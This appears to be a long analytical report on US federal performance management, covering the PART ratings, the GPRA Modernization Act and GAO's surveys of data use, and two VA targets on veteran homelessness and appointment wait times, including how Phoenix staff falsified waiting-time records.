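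In their companion study of the 2004 budget, which covered the first 234 programs, ten points were worth only about one percentage point. The effect disappeared when they used a two-stage model to separate merit from politics. The model relied on differences in scores associated with how a program's managers were chosen. Gilmour and Lewis also found that scores affected proposals only in departments whose work Republicans had traditionally opposed or wanted to abolish, such as Education and the EPA, but they did not find that partisan difference again in the 2005 budget. Together, the studies make it likely that scores influenced the president's proposals, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

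The results section made up half of the total score but counted for less in the budget than the purpose section. Gilmour and Lewis entered the four section scores into their 2005 model separately. Among the older programs, ten extra points for purpose were associated with 3.3 percentage points more money, compared with 2.4 for ten extra points for results. Among the newly graded programs, the figures were 5.8 for purpose and roughly zero for results. One of the purpose questions was whether the program met a real need, which is partly a political judgement. OMB was therefore rewarding programs for having aims it understood and agreed with at least as much as for achieving them.

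Gilmour and Lewis suspected that OMB fell back on the purpose score because so many programs had no good metrics. Their evidence is mixed. Among the older programs, the purpose score counted for more where the metrics were adequate, the opposite of what they expected.

Scores also mattered most for the smallest programs. Among the older programs, ten points were worth about 13 percentage points to a program with a budget under $75 million, about 4 to a medium-sized one, and less than 1 to a program above $500 million. The newly graded programs showed no statistically reliable difference by size, although GAO had found a pattern like that of the older programs in the 2004 budget. The likely reason is that large programs have powerful supporters, whereas OMB could propose to abolish a small program without much opposition.

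### Why Congress made little use of the ratings

The president only proposes a budget, and Congress decides what each program receives. Wang and Biedermann (2012), in *PART*, compared the ratings of 977 programs with changes in their appropriations between 2004 and 2008, adjusting for factors such as lobbying and staff numbers. Programs with higher scores did slightly better, but the difference was far from statistically significant, with p-values of 0.74 and 0.61 in the two main models. However, the standard error printed for the first model contradicts its p-value, because it would make the result significant. The changes in appropriations also varied so widely that a small effect would have been hard to detect.

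Heinrich also found that in the health programs, neither the scores nor the quality of the evidence predicted how much funding changed between the year before the review and 2008, though an agency's prominence in Congress did. Heinrich measured the changes in dollars rather than percentages, so a few huge programs may have hidden an effect on the small ones. One study that Heinrich reviews, by Lloyd Blanchard, did find that programs with better results scores received more from Congress, especially in 2006. On balance, the evidence indicates that the ratings had little effect on appropriations.

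GAO interviewed staff of the House and Senate committees that dealt with four agencies, and most said they did not use the ratings. Many could not tell from OMB's one-page summaries how it had reached a rating. OMB gave an "ineffective" rating to a program that helps pay for health workers' training. Committee staff said OMB would have made a stronger case by showing that the program failed at its purpose, which was to get these workers into areas that lacked them. The full worksheets were online, but many staff found them too slow to search or too hard to use.

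OMB's choice of programs and metrics was another obstacle. Appropriations staff often set funding for single projects, so a rating for a bundle of loosely related projects was little help to them. They also wanted figures on outputs and workload, which OMB treated as second best. If a committee knows how many people an agency serves and what it costs to serve each one, it can work out how much service an appropriation will buy. It can't work that out from an outcome such as a national death rate.

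Some congressional staff doubted that OMB could be neutral, since it works for the president, and a couple suggested having an independent body rate programs instead. Most asked only that OMB consult them early about which programs it would review and when, what methods and evidence it would use, and how it would present the results. House appropriators wanted to approve the methodology themselves. OMB recorded about 21 meetings with congressional staff between February and June 2005, but it mostly used its outreach to explain the process or present finished ratings.

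In one case, the administration cited low scores when it proposed merging 18 community development programs into one grant, and several committees held hearings. Congress refused to move the largest program to another department, but the House voted to cut the program's main grants by $250 million and the Senate by $347 million. The scores may have helped justify those cuts, though GAO does not show that they caused them.

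### Which agencies carried the burden

Lavertu, Lewis and Moynihan (2012), in *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort*, studied how much effort agencies put into the reviews. They used a 2007–2008 survey sent to 7,448 federal administrators and program managers. A third responded, and 1,000 of them said their agency had been through PART.

In the survey, people in agencies with liberal missions and staff reported putting more effort into the conservative president's reform than people in conservative agencies did, whatever their own politics and whether or not they thought a poor score would cost their agency money. Lavertu and colleagues had predicted this because OMB could see how much work an agency had done. OMB required documents for every claim, so an agency that expected a sceptical examiner had good reason to prepare more of them.

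Part of the difference arose because liberal agencies tended to be smaller, had more programs to review and ran more regulatory programs, whose reviews took more work. The survey therefore doesn't show that OMB set out to burden its opponents, and it relies on officials' accounts of their own agencies' effort. But the burden did fall more heavily on liberal agencies, and earlier research that Lavertu and colleagues cite found that these agencies also received lower scores. A reform with that record was unlikely to have much support in the next Democratic administration.

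### What improved after a poor rating

Most of the improvements that followed PART were in measurement. Gilmour traced 98 programs that OMB had labelled "results not demonstrated" in the first year. By the 2007 budget, 62 of them had metrics that OMB accepted and a proper rating. At the EPA, nine of the first ten programs received the label, but only six of 46 had it a few years later.

The State Department's Support for Eastern European Democracy program, which made hundreds of grants to countries of the former Soviet bloc, got a low rating at its first review. Its staff then replaced their metrics with much more ambitious ones, including the political freedom scores that the organisation Freedom House gives countries. These scores may rise for reasons unrelated to American grants, or fall because of a coup. The OMB examiner asked the staff whether they were willing to be held accountable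 for such a metric anyway, and they said yes. Gilmour argues that this gave them every incentive to pick grants that would work, but he gives no example of a grant they made or withdrew as a result.

A Department of Energy program that funds basic research provides better evidence of changed practice, although it was already among the highest-rated. At its OMB examiner's suggestion, the program invited outside scientists to review how it awarded grants. The scientists made significant criticisms, and the program adopted changes they recommended. Officials at the Small Business Administration told GAO that PART and the related White House scorecard had moved them away from "analysis by anecdote". They began to look at their programs' impact on small businesses instead of mainly counting loans.

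OMB also attached recommendations to its ratings. Of the 797 recommendations OMB reported on from the first two years, agencies had fully carried out 30 percent by February 2005. Nearly half of the completed ones concerned measurement, such as developing a new metric. By that February OMB had made more than 1,700 recommendations, but it declined to rank them because it did not want agencies to neglect any. Agencies could not act on all of them at once, so they had to set priorities themselves.

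### Why PART ended

Barack Obama discontinued PART soon after taking office in 2009. He did not need Congress's approval because no law required the ratings. Representative Todd Platts had sponsored a bill to make OMB assess programs every five years, but it had not reached a House floor vote when Gilmour wrote in 2006.

Obama's most plausible reasons for ending PART were political. PART was closely identified with his predecessor. It had also imposed the most work on liberal agencies, and Lavertu and colleagues think this imbalance was likely to undermine it. Congress had little reason to defend ratings it seldom used. The new administration remained interested in rigorous evaluation, as Heinrich notes, but replaced the ratings with a few priority goals for each agency.

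### The answers for PART

1. **Did OMB and the agencies produce the ratings on time?** Very nearly. OMB had aimed to assess every program by 2007. By January 2009 it had assessed 1,017, which accounted for 98 percent of the federal budget.

2. **What did the ratings cost?** Nobody seems to have added it up, but they took a great deal of staff time. OMB's managers expected the work to get lighter with practice. Instead, its staff told GAO that reassessing a program took almost as long as assessing it the first time. Labor Department officials said they had to take people off their normal work to help examiners understand the programs.

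3. **How many metrics were there, and were they valid?** Many more programs had metrics that OMB accepted. The share labelled "results not demonstrated" fell from 50 percent in 2002 to 17 percent in 2009. Some of this may reflect practice at answering the questions or more lenient examiners, a possibility that Heinrich takes from earlier research. OMB's approval also did not make a metric valid, as the cost figure for Job Corps shows.

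4. **Did decisions change?** The president's budget proposals probably did, mainly for small programs. Appropriations changed little if at all, and most of the changes inside agencies were to the metrics.

5. **Did outcomes improve?** There is no good evidence that they did. In 2009 OMB counted 80 percent of programs as "performing", but this included every program rated "adequate", and the judgement rested on OMB's own scores.

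## Priority goals and quarterly reviews after 2010

The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010 wrote the Obama administration's priority goals into law. It kept the plans and reports required by the 1993 Act and added duties meant to get officials to use them. Moynihan and Kroll (2016) note in *Performance Management Routines That Work?* that an explicit goal of the new law was to get managers to use performance data, which earlier federal reforms had failed to do. The 2010 Act is therefore the best federal test of whether Congress can use legislation to get officials to use performance data as well as produce plans and reports.

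### What the Act changed

*Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes the revisions as substantial. The table pairs the main changes with the earlier failures they could help to fix.

| New requirement | How it works | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agency priority goals | Every two years, the heads of certain agencies choose a subset of goals as their highest priorities | Agencies had many goals in no order of importance, and OMB declined to rank its 1,700 PART recommendations |
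| Goal leaders | The agency names an official who answers for each performance goal | GPRA named nobody below the agency head |
| Data-driven reviews | Agency leaders meet at least once a quarter to go through the data on priority goals | Annual reports came out six months after the year ended |
| Cross-agency priority goals | OMB sets four-year goals that several agencies share | By 2004 OMB had not fully carried out GPRA's requirement for a government-wide performance plan |
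| New timetable | Strategic plans and cross-agency goals follow the presidential term | An agency might update its plan a year before an election and then start again |

GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) explicitly links the cross-agency goals to GAO's 2004 complaint that overlapping missions made it hard for agencies to deal with shared problems such as drug control and homeland security. Some of the other links are inferences from earlier failures.

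The data-driven review is the change aimed most directly at getting agencies to use performance data. Agency leaders meet regularly to review progress on selected goals and assign follow-up. In the form GAO recommends, staff prepare the figures beforehand, and the people who could fix a problem attend. Managers have to explain why a goal is behind and propose a remedy, and leaders keep asking about the problem until someone has dealt with it. Managers will find it harder to ignore a figure that leaders will ask about in three months than one in an annual report.

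The law requires these reviews only for priority goals, such as reducing homelessness among veterans, so an agency can leave out its other programs. The reviews can also become another formality. In *The New Federal Performance System*, a report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government, Moynihan warned that agency leaders might focus on compliance instead of improving performance.

### GAO's index of reported use

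In 2007, GAO built an index to track how much federal managers used their metrics. It averages their answers, scored from 1 to 5, to 11 questions from GAO surveys. Six questions are about how far managers use performance information for particular tasks, such as allocating resources or correcting problems. Three are about the agency's management, including whether it bases program changes on performance information. The other two are about how much attention people pay to such information. Every agency has equal weight, so the National Science Foundation counts as much as the Department of Defense.

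| Survey | Use index | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3.46 | 3.43 to 3.49 |
| 2013 | 3.41 | 3.38 to 3.44 |
| 2017 | 3.39 | 3.36 to 3.42 |
| 2020 | 3.64 | 3.61 to 3.67 |

The 2013 survey came too early to judge the Act, whose first full planning cycle began in 2014. The 2017 survey was a fairer test. GAO sampled 4,395 managers, of whom about 67 percent responded, and found that the use of performance information had generally not improved since 2013. The index was slightly lower than before the Act, a statistically significant difference.

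Three years later the results were much better. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021) reports on a survey of 3,993 managers, with a response rate of 56 percent. The index had risen by 0.25 points, equivalent to one manager in four moving up a step on every question. GAO also compared each of the 24 agencies with its previous result on each of the 11 questions. Of these 264 comparisons, 10 showed a significant increase in 2017, when chance alone would produce about seven, and 84 did in 2020. The share of managers who said that management based changes to their programs on performance information to a great or very great extent rose from 25 to 42 percent.

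On some questions the improvement looks smaller over a longer period. Two of the six questions about particular tasks go back to 1997, and GAO reports the results for these as percentages of the managers who had performance information. Among those managers, 60 percent used it substantially to allocate resources in 1997, compared with 61 percent in 2020. The share who used it substantially to adopt new approaches or change work processes fell from 65 to 60 percent. More managers had metrics by 2020, so the share of all managers who used them did rise. By a rough calculation, it went from 45 to 54 percent for allocating resources and from 49 to 53 percent for new approaches. These are modest gains for 23 years of reform. The share of managers who said management bases program changes on performance information rose more, from 17 percent in 1997 to 42 percent in 2020, but most of that rise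 came after 2017.

GAO did not examine why the index rose in 2020, and it did not check managers' answers against other evidence. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act had just given agencies evaluation officers and chief data officers. The survey also ran from July to December 2020, during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many agencies had unusual reasons to watch their figures. Fewer managers responded than in 2017. GAO adjusted its results for differences in response rates by agency, age and senior executive status, but it could not adjust for managers' interest in performance measurement, which may also have affected whether they responded.

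Still, some of the rise is probably real. The share of managers who said their agency had offered training in using performance information for decisions rose from 48 to 57 percent, and that question is more factual than most. The share who got performance information in time for it to be useful rose from 44 to 56 percent.

No newer reading seems to exist. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2025) still cites the 2020 survey as evidence that use has improved.

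### How much the reviews explain

In 2020, 42 percent of managers said they were somewhat or very familiar with their agency's data-driven reviews. GAO grouped these managers by how much their programs were subject to the reviews.

| Extent to which the program was subject to reviews | Average use index |
|---|---|
| None | 3.21 |
| Small | 3.10 |
| Moderate | 3.59 |
| Great | 3.97 |
| Very great | 4.33 |

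The gap between the top and bottom groups is 1.12 points, more than four times the rise in the government-wide index between 2017 and 2020. This does not show that agencies should review everything, because the same managers reported both how much their programs were reviewed and how much they used metrics, so a manager with a high opinion of performance management could score highly on both. Agencies also did not choose programs for review at random. A program with good data and an interested leader is easier to review, and its manager would probably have used the data without a review.

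The two scales also overlap in what they measure, so some of the gap follows from how they are defined. A data-driven review is a meeting at which leaders use performance information, and one of the 11 questions in the index is whether top leaders are committed to using it.

In GAO's statistical analysis, the agency a manager worked for explained only 3 percent of the variation in index scores. When GAO added answers to 33 other questions from the same survey, the model explained 80 percent. So managers at the same agency, with the same leaders, gave very different answers, while each manager's own answers tended to be consistent. Differences between programs within an agency account for some of this, and managers' general enthusiasm or cynicism probably accounts for some too.

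In the same analysis, managers' use of performance information was most strongly associated with regularly communicating that information to others, sharing definitions of the metrics with their staff and having metrics they considered meaningful. Top leaders' commitment to results had no reliable association with use once GAO took the other answers into account.

Even a generous estimate of the reviews' effect would explain only part of the improvement in 2020. MeriTalk reports that the share of managers familiar with the reviews rose from 35 percent in 2017 to 42 percent in 2020. Suppose the reviews caused the whole 1.12-point gap, and all the newly familiar managers went from no reviews to very extensive ones. The government-wide index would then have risen by about 0.08 points (7 percent of 1.12), a third of the actual rise. Most of the improvement therefore came from something else,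 unless reviews also became much more extensive for managers who already knew about them.

### Why two similar studies disagreed

Moynihan worked on two studies that applied the same strategy to different reforms. He and Stéphane Lavertu published the first, *Does Involvement in Performance Reforms Encourage Performance Information Use?*, in 2012. It used two surveys of federal managers to test whether those who were more involved in GPRA's processes or PART's reviews used performance information more.

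In a summary for Brookings (2016), a Washington research institute, Moynihan and Lavertu report that involvement generally had little direct effect on purposeful use and was more strongly associated with passive use, such as revising metrics to satisfy the rules. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2011) quotes a finding that extra attention from OMB seemed "negatively related" to using data to solve problems and manage employees. The IBM Center takes this to mean that OMB's focus on compliance may have undercut the law's purpose. But OMB may have paid more attention to programs that were already in trouble, in which case its attention did not cause the weaker use of data.

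Moynihan and Lavertu pointed to the kind of regular meeting that the new law required, rather than concluding that routines were useless. Moynihan and Kroll then tested such meetings with data from a GAO survey of managers. Government Executive (2016) dates that survey to 2014, but GAO did not survey managers that year. The data must come from the 2013 survey, whose results for each agency GAO published in September 2014.

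An abstract for the conference version, *A Performance Management Reform That Works?*, describes a model that tested whether managers' involvement in the Act's new routines, the main explanatory variable, was correlated with different types of data use. The researchers could include many controls, including agency fixed effects, which remove any difference that all managers at an agency share. This time, involvement was correlated with greater use of data for substantive decisions. Moynihan and Kroll found "reason for optimism", according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016), whereas they wrote that the earlier reforms had "failed to meet their own basic goal".

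The contrast between the studies is better evidence than either result alone. If enthusiastic managers gave high answers to everything, those involved in GPRA and PART should also have reported more purposeful use of performance data, but they did not. This suggests that the 2010 routines had something the older ones lacked, and the obvious candidate is a meeting where somebody has to discuss the data.

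But the contrast is not conclusive, because taking part in a data-driven review already involves using data, while a manager can be involved in GPRA by filling in forms. Agency fixed effects also provide only a limited safeguard, because differences between agencies accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in use in GAO's 2020 data. Removing them leaves nearly all the differences between individual managers.

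Moynihan and Kroll's result is compatible with the index not rising between 2007 and 2017 if the routines worked but reached few people. GAO's 2017 survey supports this reading. It found limited efforts to spread such practices to lower levels of agencies, and about two-thirds of managers were not familiar with the reviews. Data-driven reviews probably do increase the use of performance information among the managers who attend them, but by less than the 1.12-point gap implies.

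### Goals that several agencies share

The cross-agency goals have a more uneven record. For its 2026 report, GAO consulted 14 people: former OMB officials, former leaders of cross-agency goals and outside specialists. They thought the goals had sometimes helped settle who was responsible for what and get agencies working together. They named infrastructure permits, customer service and security clearances as successes. Former officials said the permitting goal had a clear leadership structure and steady funding, and customer service gained momentum because senior leaders publicly made it a priority.

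Other goals did worse, especially when political leaders wrote them with little help from career staff. Agencies were then unsure what OMB expected of them or whether it was feasible. One participant said that change "cannot be a center-of-government initiative" and has to happen inside agencies over the long term. These are recollections from participants, most of whom worked on the goals, and GAO did not try to verify them.

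OMB's goals for 2022 to 2025 show how a government can comply only partly with such a law. OMB designated the seven goals in August 2022, five months after the budget they should have accompanied. The law requires goals in five areas of management, but OMB covered three and left out information technology and federal property, both long-standing problems. Under its customer service goal, OMB said all the main public-facing services would have staff with the required skills by the end of fiscal year 2024. It did not define the skills or say how it would measure them, so nobody could tell whether the services had met the deadline.

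GAO's own count of closed recommendations is also an imperfect measure of progress. By July 2025, GAO had closed 96 of its 114 recommendations about the Act, including all 53 addressed to agencies. It had also recommended that OMB ensure final results were reported for each set of cross-agency goals. GAO marked this recommendation as implemented in April 2025 because Congress had made such reports compulsory, without waiting to see whether OMB would produce one.

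### The 2024 Act and the missing reviews

Since 2012, OMB had told agencies to hold an annual strategic review of all the objectives in their strategic plans, not just the priority goals. The *Federal Agency Performance Act of 2024* made this review a legal requirement. The agency head and chief operating officer must lead it, involve people inside and outside the agency, and report the results in the annual performance report. The Act also requires every cross-agency goal to have at least two leaders, including one from the Executive Office of the President and one from a contributing agency.

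In a separate June 2026 report on how the Act was working, also titled *Government Performance Management* (2026), GAO found that OMB's August 2025 guidance covered only 10 of the Act's 15 requirements for strategic reviews. Four of the other five concerned who should take part, including the agency's data and evaluation officials and people from outside the agency.

The fifth gap matters more for judging results. OMB told agencies that in the year of a presidential transition they need not report on old goals that no longer match the new administration's priorities. OMB has included a similar exception in its guidance since 2017, but the 2024 Act does not allow it. The exception lets a new administration leave out its predecessor's results just when they would be most useful for comparison.

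GAO also looked at four agencies, and only the Department of Homeland Security had held a strategic review in 2025. Its staff had begun preparing in the autumn of 2024, before Congress passed the Act. The State Department said it had been busy restructuring and that its reviews of contracts and foreign aid had served a similar purpose. The Treasury had worked on its next strategic plan instead, with contributions from about 80 of its leaders. Officials at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, said OMB had told them in July 2025 not to hold a review. They gave GAO no document to confirm this, and OMB did not comment on GAO's report.

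Four agencies are a small sample, and 2025 was the first year under both the law and a new administration. But these agencies had held strategic reviews before. GAO picked them from 13 whose reviews it had studied earlier, and the Treasury had held one as recently as 2024. Lori Atkinson, who directed GAO's work, told Federal News Network in *The government needs to do more to measure agency performance* that two years without a review would be "like flying blind". The Treasury and the General Services Administration planned to resume their reviews in 2026. The State Department agreed with GAO that it should hold one that year, but in June it still had no timetable.

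The cross-agency goals were in a similar state. In December 2025 OMB published a President's Management Agenda with eight goals and 30 objectives, and said the agenda met the legal requirement for priority goals. When the president's budget came out in April 2026, OMB had not said which of these were the cross-agency goals or how agencies would carry them out. The law requires quarterly progress reports on Performance.gov for both agency and cross-agency priority goals. By June, OMB had archived the previous administration's material on the site and posted the new agenda, but had not otherwise updated it.

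The events of 2025 and 2026 suggest that being a statute gives GPRA only limited protection. A statutory duty can survive a change of president, but the reviews depend on leaders choosing to hold them, and GAO can only recommend that they do.

### The answers for the 2010 Act

1. **Did OMB and the agencies produce the documents on time?** Only some of them. OMB published regular quarterly updates on its cross-agency goals from April 2023 to April 2024, but in 2017 GAO had found that quarterly reporting on earlier goals had stopped. The Act also requires a public list of all federal programs, which would help with the inconsistent definitions that troubled PART. OMB had not completed it by September 2024, more than 13 years after the Act became law.

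2. **What did they cost?** There seems to be no overall figure. The former officials whom GAO consulted described shortages of money and staff, and one called dedicated funding for the cross-agency goals "a game changer". This suggests that the work was far from free.

3. **How many metrics were there, and were they valid?** In 2020, 88 percent of managers had performance information, about the same as in 2003, so the Act did little to spread metrics further. Checks on their quality came slowly. In 2015 GAO asked six agencies to explain better how they ensured the quality of the data behind their priority goals, and the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior posted their explanations in 2022.

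4. **Did decisions change?** Probably more than under GPRA alone, judging by managers' answers in 2020. There are also some specific examples. NASA, which has a history of late and over-budget projects, began collecting project data in a central repository that its leaders review and discuss. The Treasury used new metrics for environmental sustainability when it prepared its budget request for fiscal year 2024.

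5. **Did outcomes improve?** The surveys cannot answer this, because they ask managers whether they consult data and not whether the public is better off. The successes that former officials named are plausible, but GAO's report gives no comparison with what would have happened without the goals.

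## Two targets at the Department of Veterans Affairs: homelessness and waiting times

Two targets at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) are better evidence of whether reported numbers are true than surveys of federal managers, which only show how often people consult metrics. In the early 2010s VA was trying to end homelessness among veterans and to see patients within 14 days. Both targets had the same leader, Eric Shinseki, who was secretary from 2009 to 2014. The number of homeless veterans fell by more than half. Recorded waiting times also fell, but largely because clerks were entering false dates.

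### The homelessness goal

In 2010 a council of 19 federal agencies published a plan to end homelessness, and VA set out to end it among veterans by 2015. VA shared this priority goal with the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which funds rent subsidies.

The metric was the number of veterans who were homeless on a single night in January. O'Toole, Pape and colleagues (2024) describe the count in *Changes in Homelessness Among US Veterans*, a study written largely by VA staff. Volunteers in each community count people sleeping outdoors, in emergency shelters or in transitional housing. HUD sponsors the count, and regional or local planning bodies (388 in 2022) report the results. Researchers have argued about its accuracy for years, but O'Toole and colleagues consider it the best national data available.

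The main tool was a housing voucher program. HUD pays rental assistance and VA provides supportive services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veterans and Homelessness*. VA also adopted a "housing first" policy, which offers people a home without requiring them to be sober or employed beforehand. Some staff resisted because they thought people should earn their housing.

HUD began holding data-driven reviews, called HUDStat, in October 2010. Shaun Donovan, then HUD secretary, led them, and leaders from HUD and VA met quarterly to review progress on the veterans' goal. An official told Miller, a Federal News Network reporter, that HUD compared results over time, between places and between programs. According to HUD, participants at one meeting used the data and follow-up questions to identify specific obstacles to the goal and drew up a plan to overcome them.

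### The counts since 2010

The figures below up to 2022 come from O'Toole and colleagues. Later figures come from Audacy's *Veteran homelessness drops by 7.5 percent in 2024* and Slayton's *Veteran homelessness dropped only 1% during 2024* (2026).

| Year | Homeless veterans in the January count | Vouchers allocated so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 60,998 | Not given |
| 2010 | 74,087 | 30,556 |
| 2016 | 39,471 | 87,552 |
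| 2022 | 33,129 | 109,879 |
| 2023 | 35,574 | Not given |
| 2024 | 32,882 | Not given |
| 2025 | 32,495 | Not given |

VA and HUD missed the 2015 target by a wide margin, and the published count made this obvious. But the number of homeless veterans had nearly halved in six years. Progress since then has been slow and has varied by place. Jennings (2026), in *Homeless veteran numbers see long-term decline in most states*, found that the count fell by 78 percent in New York between 2011 and 2025 but rose by 11 percent in Oregon.

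Ludden (2026), in *Homelessness in the U.S. saw its largest drop*, reported a newer national count of nearly 700,000 homeless people, down from 745,652 in January 2025. Jennings, writing in the same week, still used 2025 as the latest year of data on veterans.

### How much of the fall the money explains

The best estimate of the vouchers' effect comes from *Housing and Urban Development–Veterans Affairs Supportive Housing Vouchers and Veterans’ Homelessness, 2007–2017* (Evans, Kroeger and colleagues, 2019), which covers about 350 areas over ten years. A simple comparison between areas could mislead, because the most disadvantaged communities received proportionately more vouchers. Evans and colleagues therefore predicted each area's vouchers partly from the national total, which local conditions could hardly affect. Each additional voucher led to 0.9 more units of supportive housing and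 one fewer homeless veteran.

On that estimate, the count of homeless veterans would have risen by roughly 22,000 between 2010 and 2016 without the additional vouchers. HUD allocated about 57,000 of them in that period, and the count fell by about 34,600. Evans and colleagues also conclude that veterans' homelessness would have risen substantially without the vouchers.

The vouchers seem to have achieved less in later years. HUD added another 22,000 between 2016 and 2022, but the count of homeless veterans fell by only 6,300. Homelessness in the whole population rose by about 6 percent over the same period, so other conditions may have offset more of the vouchers' effect than in earlier years.

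Part of the fall in the number of homeless veterans reflects a smaller veteran population rather than policy. The population shrank from 21.9 million in 2009 to 15.7 million in 2024, according to USAFacts' *How many homeless people are in the US?*. The share of veterans who were homeless therefore fell by less than the count did, though still by more than a third. But the population shrank gradually, while more than 80 percent of the fall in the count since 2010 had happened by January 2016, when HUD was adding vouchers fastest.

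It is harder to say how much the management contributed. The 2010 plan also covered homeless people who were not veterans, and volunteers counted them on the same night, but they could not get these vouchers. Waiting lists for ordinary rent vouchers have long exceeded the supply. O'Toole and colleagues report that homelessness fell by 55.3 percent among veterans between 2010 and 2022, compared with 8.6 percent overall. Excluding veterans from the total leaves a fall of only about 2.5 percent. So a national plan and a yearly count seem to have achieved little where there was no new housing. The vouchers may not account for the entire difference, though, because VA also had its own hospitals and case managers, which other homeless people lacked.

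Management probably affected how much each voucher achieved, because someone has to find a veteran and a landlord before a voucher can house anyone. According to LEO's *Lessons Learned*, a summary from the research lab behind the voucher study, 80 percent of the veterans who received vouchers were chronically homeless, so VA staff were not simply picking the people who were easiest to house, which would have been a quick way to report more placements. VA also built a dashboard that showed how many veterans each site had housed and how many nearby were still homeless, according to GovCIO Media's *How Data Visualization Helped Reduce Veteran Homelessness*.

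O'Toole and colleagues interviewed eight leaders of the program, who valued current data because it helped them adjust their approach. But they were describing their own work, and the study could not establish what caused the fall in veteran homelessness. Money probably explains most of it. The reviews and data probably helped VA and HUD spend the money well, but nobody seems to have measured how much they helped.

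### The 14-day target and managers' pay

VA's health service aimed to see patients within 14 days, and it measured the wait differently for new and existing patients. For new patients, the wait began when a clerk created the appointment or put the patient on the electronic wait list. For existing patients, it began on the "desired date", which a clerk entered as the date the patient or doctor wanted the appointment.

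Sharon Helman, who ran VA's hospital and clinics in the Phoenix area, made faster access to primary care her "Wildly Important Goal". Posters showed whether each clinic was meeting it. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) quotes her self-assessment for fiscal year 2013, in which she claimed to have raised the share of new patients seen within 14 days from 32 to 50 percent. VA considered this self-assessment in her performance rating that year, and the rating brought her a 1.5 percent raise, to $172,449, and an award of $8,495.

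Part of doctors' performance pay also depended on how soon they had a third free appointment, a common metric in private medicine that skips the first two free slots because they may only be cancellations. Managers reported that the average for new patients fell from 231 days in October 2012 to 12 in August 2013. By then, about 1,200 veterans were on the electronic wait list without an appointment.

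### How clerks met the target on paper

For new patients, clerks could shorten the recorded wait by starting the count late. Suppose a veteran calls on March 1 to ask for an appointment. The clerk prints out the request and leaves it in a drawer until May 20, then books an appointment for May 30. The computer records a wait of 10 days, although the veteran has waited 90. Inspectors asked 55 Phoenix staff about such printouts, and 28 had made or received them.

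For existing patients, clerks could change the desired date by finding the next open slot, asking whether the veteran could come then, and entering that date as the one the veteran had wanted. The recorded wait was then zero days. Thirty of 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors said they based the desired date on what was available. In fiscal year 2013, Phoenix recorded no wait for 66 percent of existing patients' primary care appointments.

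Some waits still exceeded 14 days, and supervisors told clerks to review these on a regular report. Eleven staff said they had "fixed" such appointments, or been told to, by rebooking the patient for the same day and time but entering a later desired date.

Giving more veterans appointments could make the figures worse. In February 2014 Christopher Burke, the head of primary care at Phoenix, tried to explain why the share of new patients seen within 14 days had dropped from 50 to 35 percent. His best guess was that clerks had become more efficient. They had been leaving many slots 30 to 90 days away empty, so the few appointments they booked were early ones. When they began filling the later slots from the wait list, more veterans got appointments but a smaller share met the target. When a doctor at another VA facility asked how Phoenix had cut its waits so sharply, Burke asked a colleague,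 "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?"

### What the inspectors found at Phoenix

The VA Office of Inspector General published its first results in May 2014, in *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths*. Inspectors took a random sample of 226 new patients' primary care appointments from fiscal year 2013 and checked when each veteran had first asked for care. VA's data showed an average wait of 24 days, with 43 percent of these patients waiting more than 14 days. The inspectors found that the average was actually 115 days and that about 84 percent had waited more than 14. At least a quarter of the patients had, however, received some other VA care, for example in the emergency department.

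Even these figures left out veterans who had not yet been seen. About 1,400 were on the electronic wait list, and inspectors found another 1,700 who were waiting for primary care but were not on it. By August, they had found more than 3,500 veterans missing from the list. VA's national system showed fewer than 300 people waiting at Phoenix because a separate data error hid most of those who were on the list.

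A whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans died while waiting. In its final report, the VA Office of Inspector General confirmed that 40 patients died while on the electronic list, but it could not conclude that late care caused any deaths. Its doctors reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died.

The problem extended beyond Phoenix. VA's own audit in 2014 found that staff at 76 percent of its facilities had been told at least once to enter a false desired date. VA had already had plenty of warning. The inspector general had published 20 reports on waiting times and access since 2005, and a senior VA official had described many of the same tricks in a memo in April 2010. Even after two of the early reports called the scheduling data unreliable, VA claimed high performance in its annual performance and accountability reports without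 disclosing the problem.

VA required facility directors to certify each year that they were following the scheduling rules. In 2013 many directors objected because they worried that inspectors might later prove them wrong. A senior official waived the requirement and had facilities assess themselves with a checklist instead. Phoenix reported that it was identifying and avoiding improper scheduling, as did 114 of the other 127 facilities that responded.

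### What happened to the metric afterwards

Shinseki resigned two days after the first report, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The acting secretary removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts, and VA took back Helman's raise and award. VA also accepted all 24 of the inspectors' recommendations, including routine checks of randomly selected appointments and an internal group to validate national performance data.

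Removing the goal from contracts weakened the reason to falsify waiting times. The validation group was a more doubtful remedy because it was to have direct access to the head of the health service, who is accountable for the same figures. Problems at Phoenix continued after the 14-day goal ended. In July 2015 a House committee sent new allegations to the VA Office of Inspector General. The blog post *Phoenix VA Caught In Appointment Cancelation Scheme, Again* reports that inspectors found Phoenix staff had improperly discontinued and cancelled referrals during 2015. It attributes part of the problem to confusion over the rules, so it is unclear whether staff were trying to improve their numbers.

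### Why one metric stayed honest

Volunteers gathered the homelessness data for local planning bodies and HUD, while VA's own clerks gathered the waiting-time data. HUD had a stake in the homelessness count because it shared the goal and published the results. The local bodies may have a stake too, since they coordinate housing funds. But for most of the people who did the counting, neither pay nor promotion depended on the result.

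VA managers therefore had little power to alter the homelessness count, because they would have needed the cooperation of volunteers in hundreds of places. A single clerk at Phoenix could change a waiting time in a few minutes, and tampering was harder to trace because the computer system's audit controls were partly switched off.

The homelessness goal came with resources, but VA set the 14-day target without working out how many doctors it would need. VA's audit concluded that the target was "simply not attainable" given the shortage of appointments. At Phoenix, for example, two urologists left in 2013 and only one was replaced. Managers responded by closing 344 pending referrals on two days without first arranging care for the patients. A shortage of doctors can't be the whole explanation, though, because Burke kept finding appointments that clerks had not filled.

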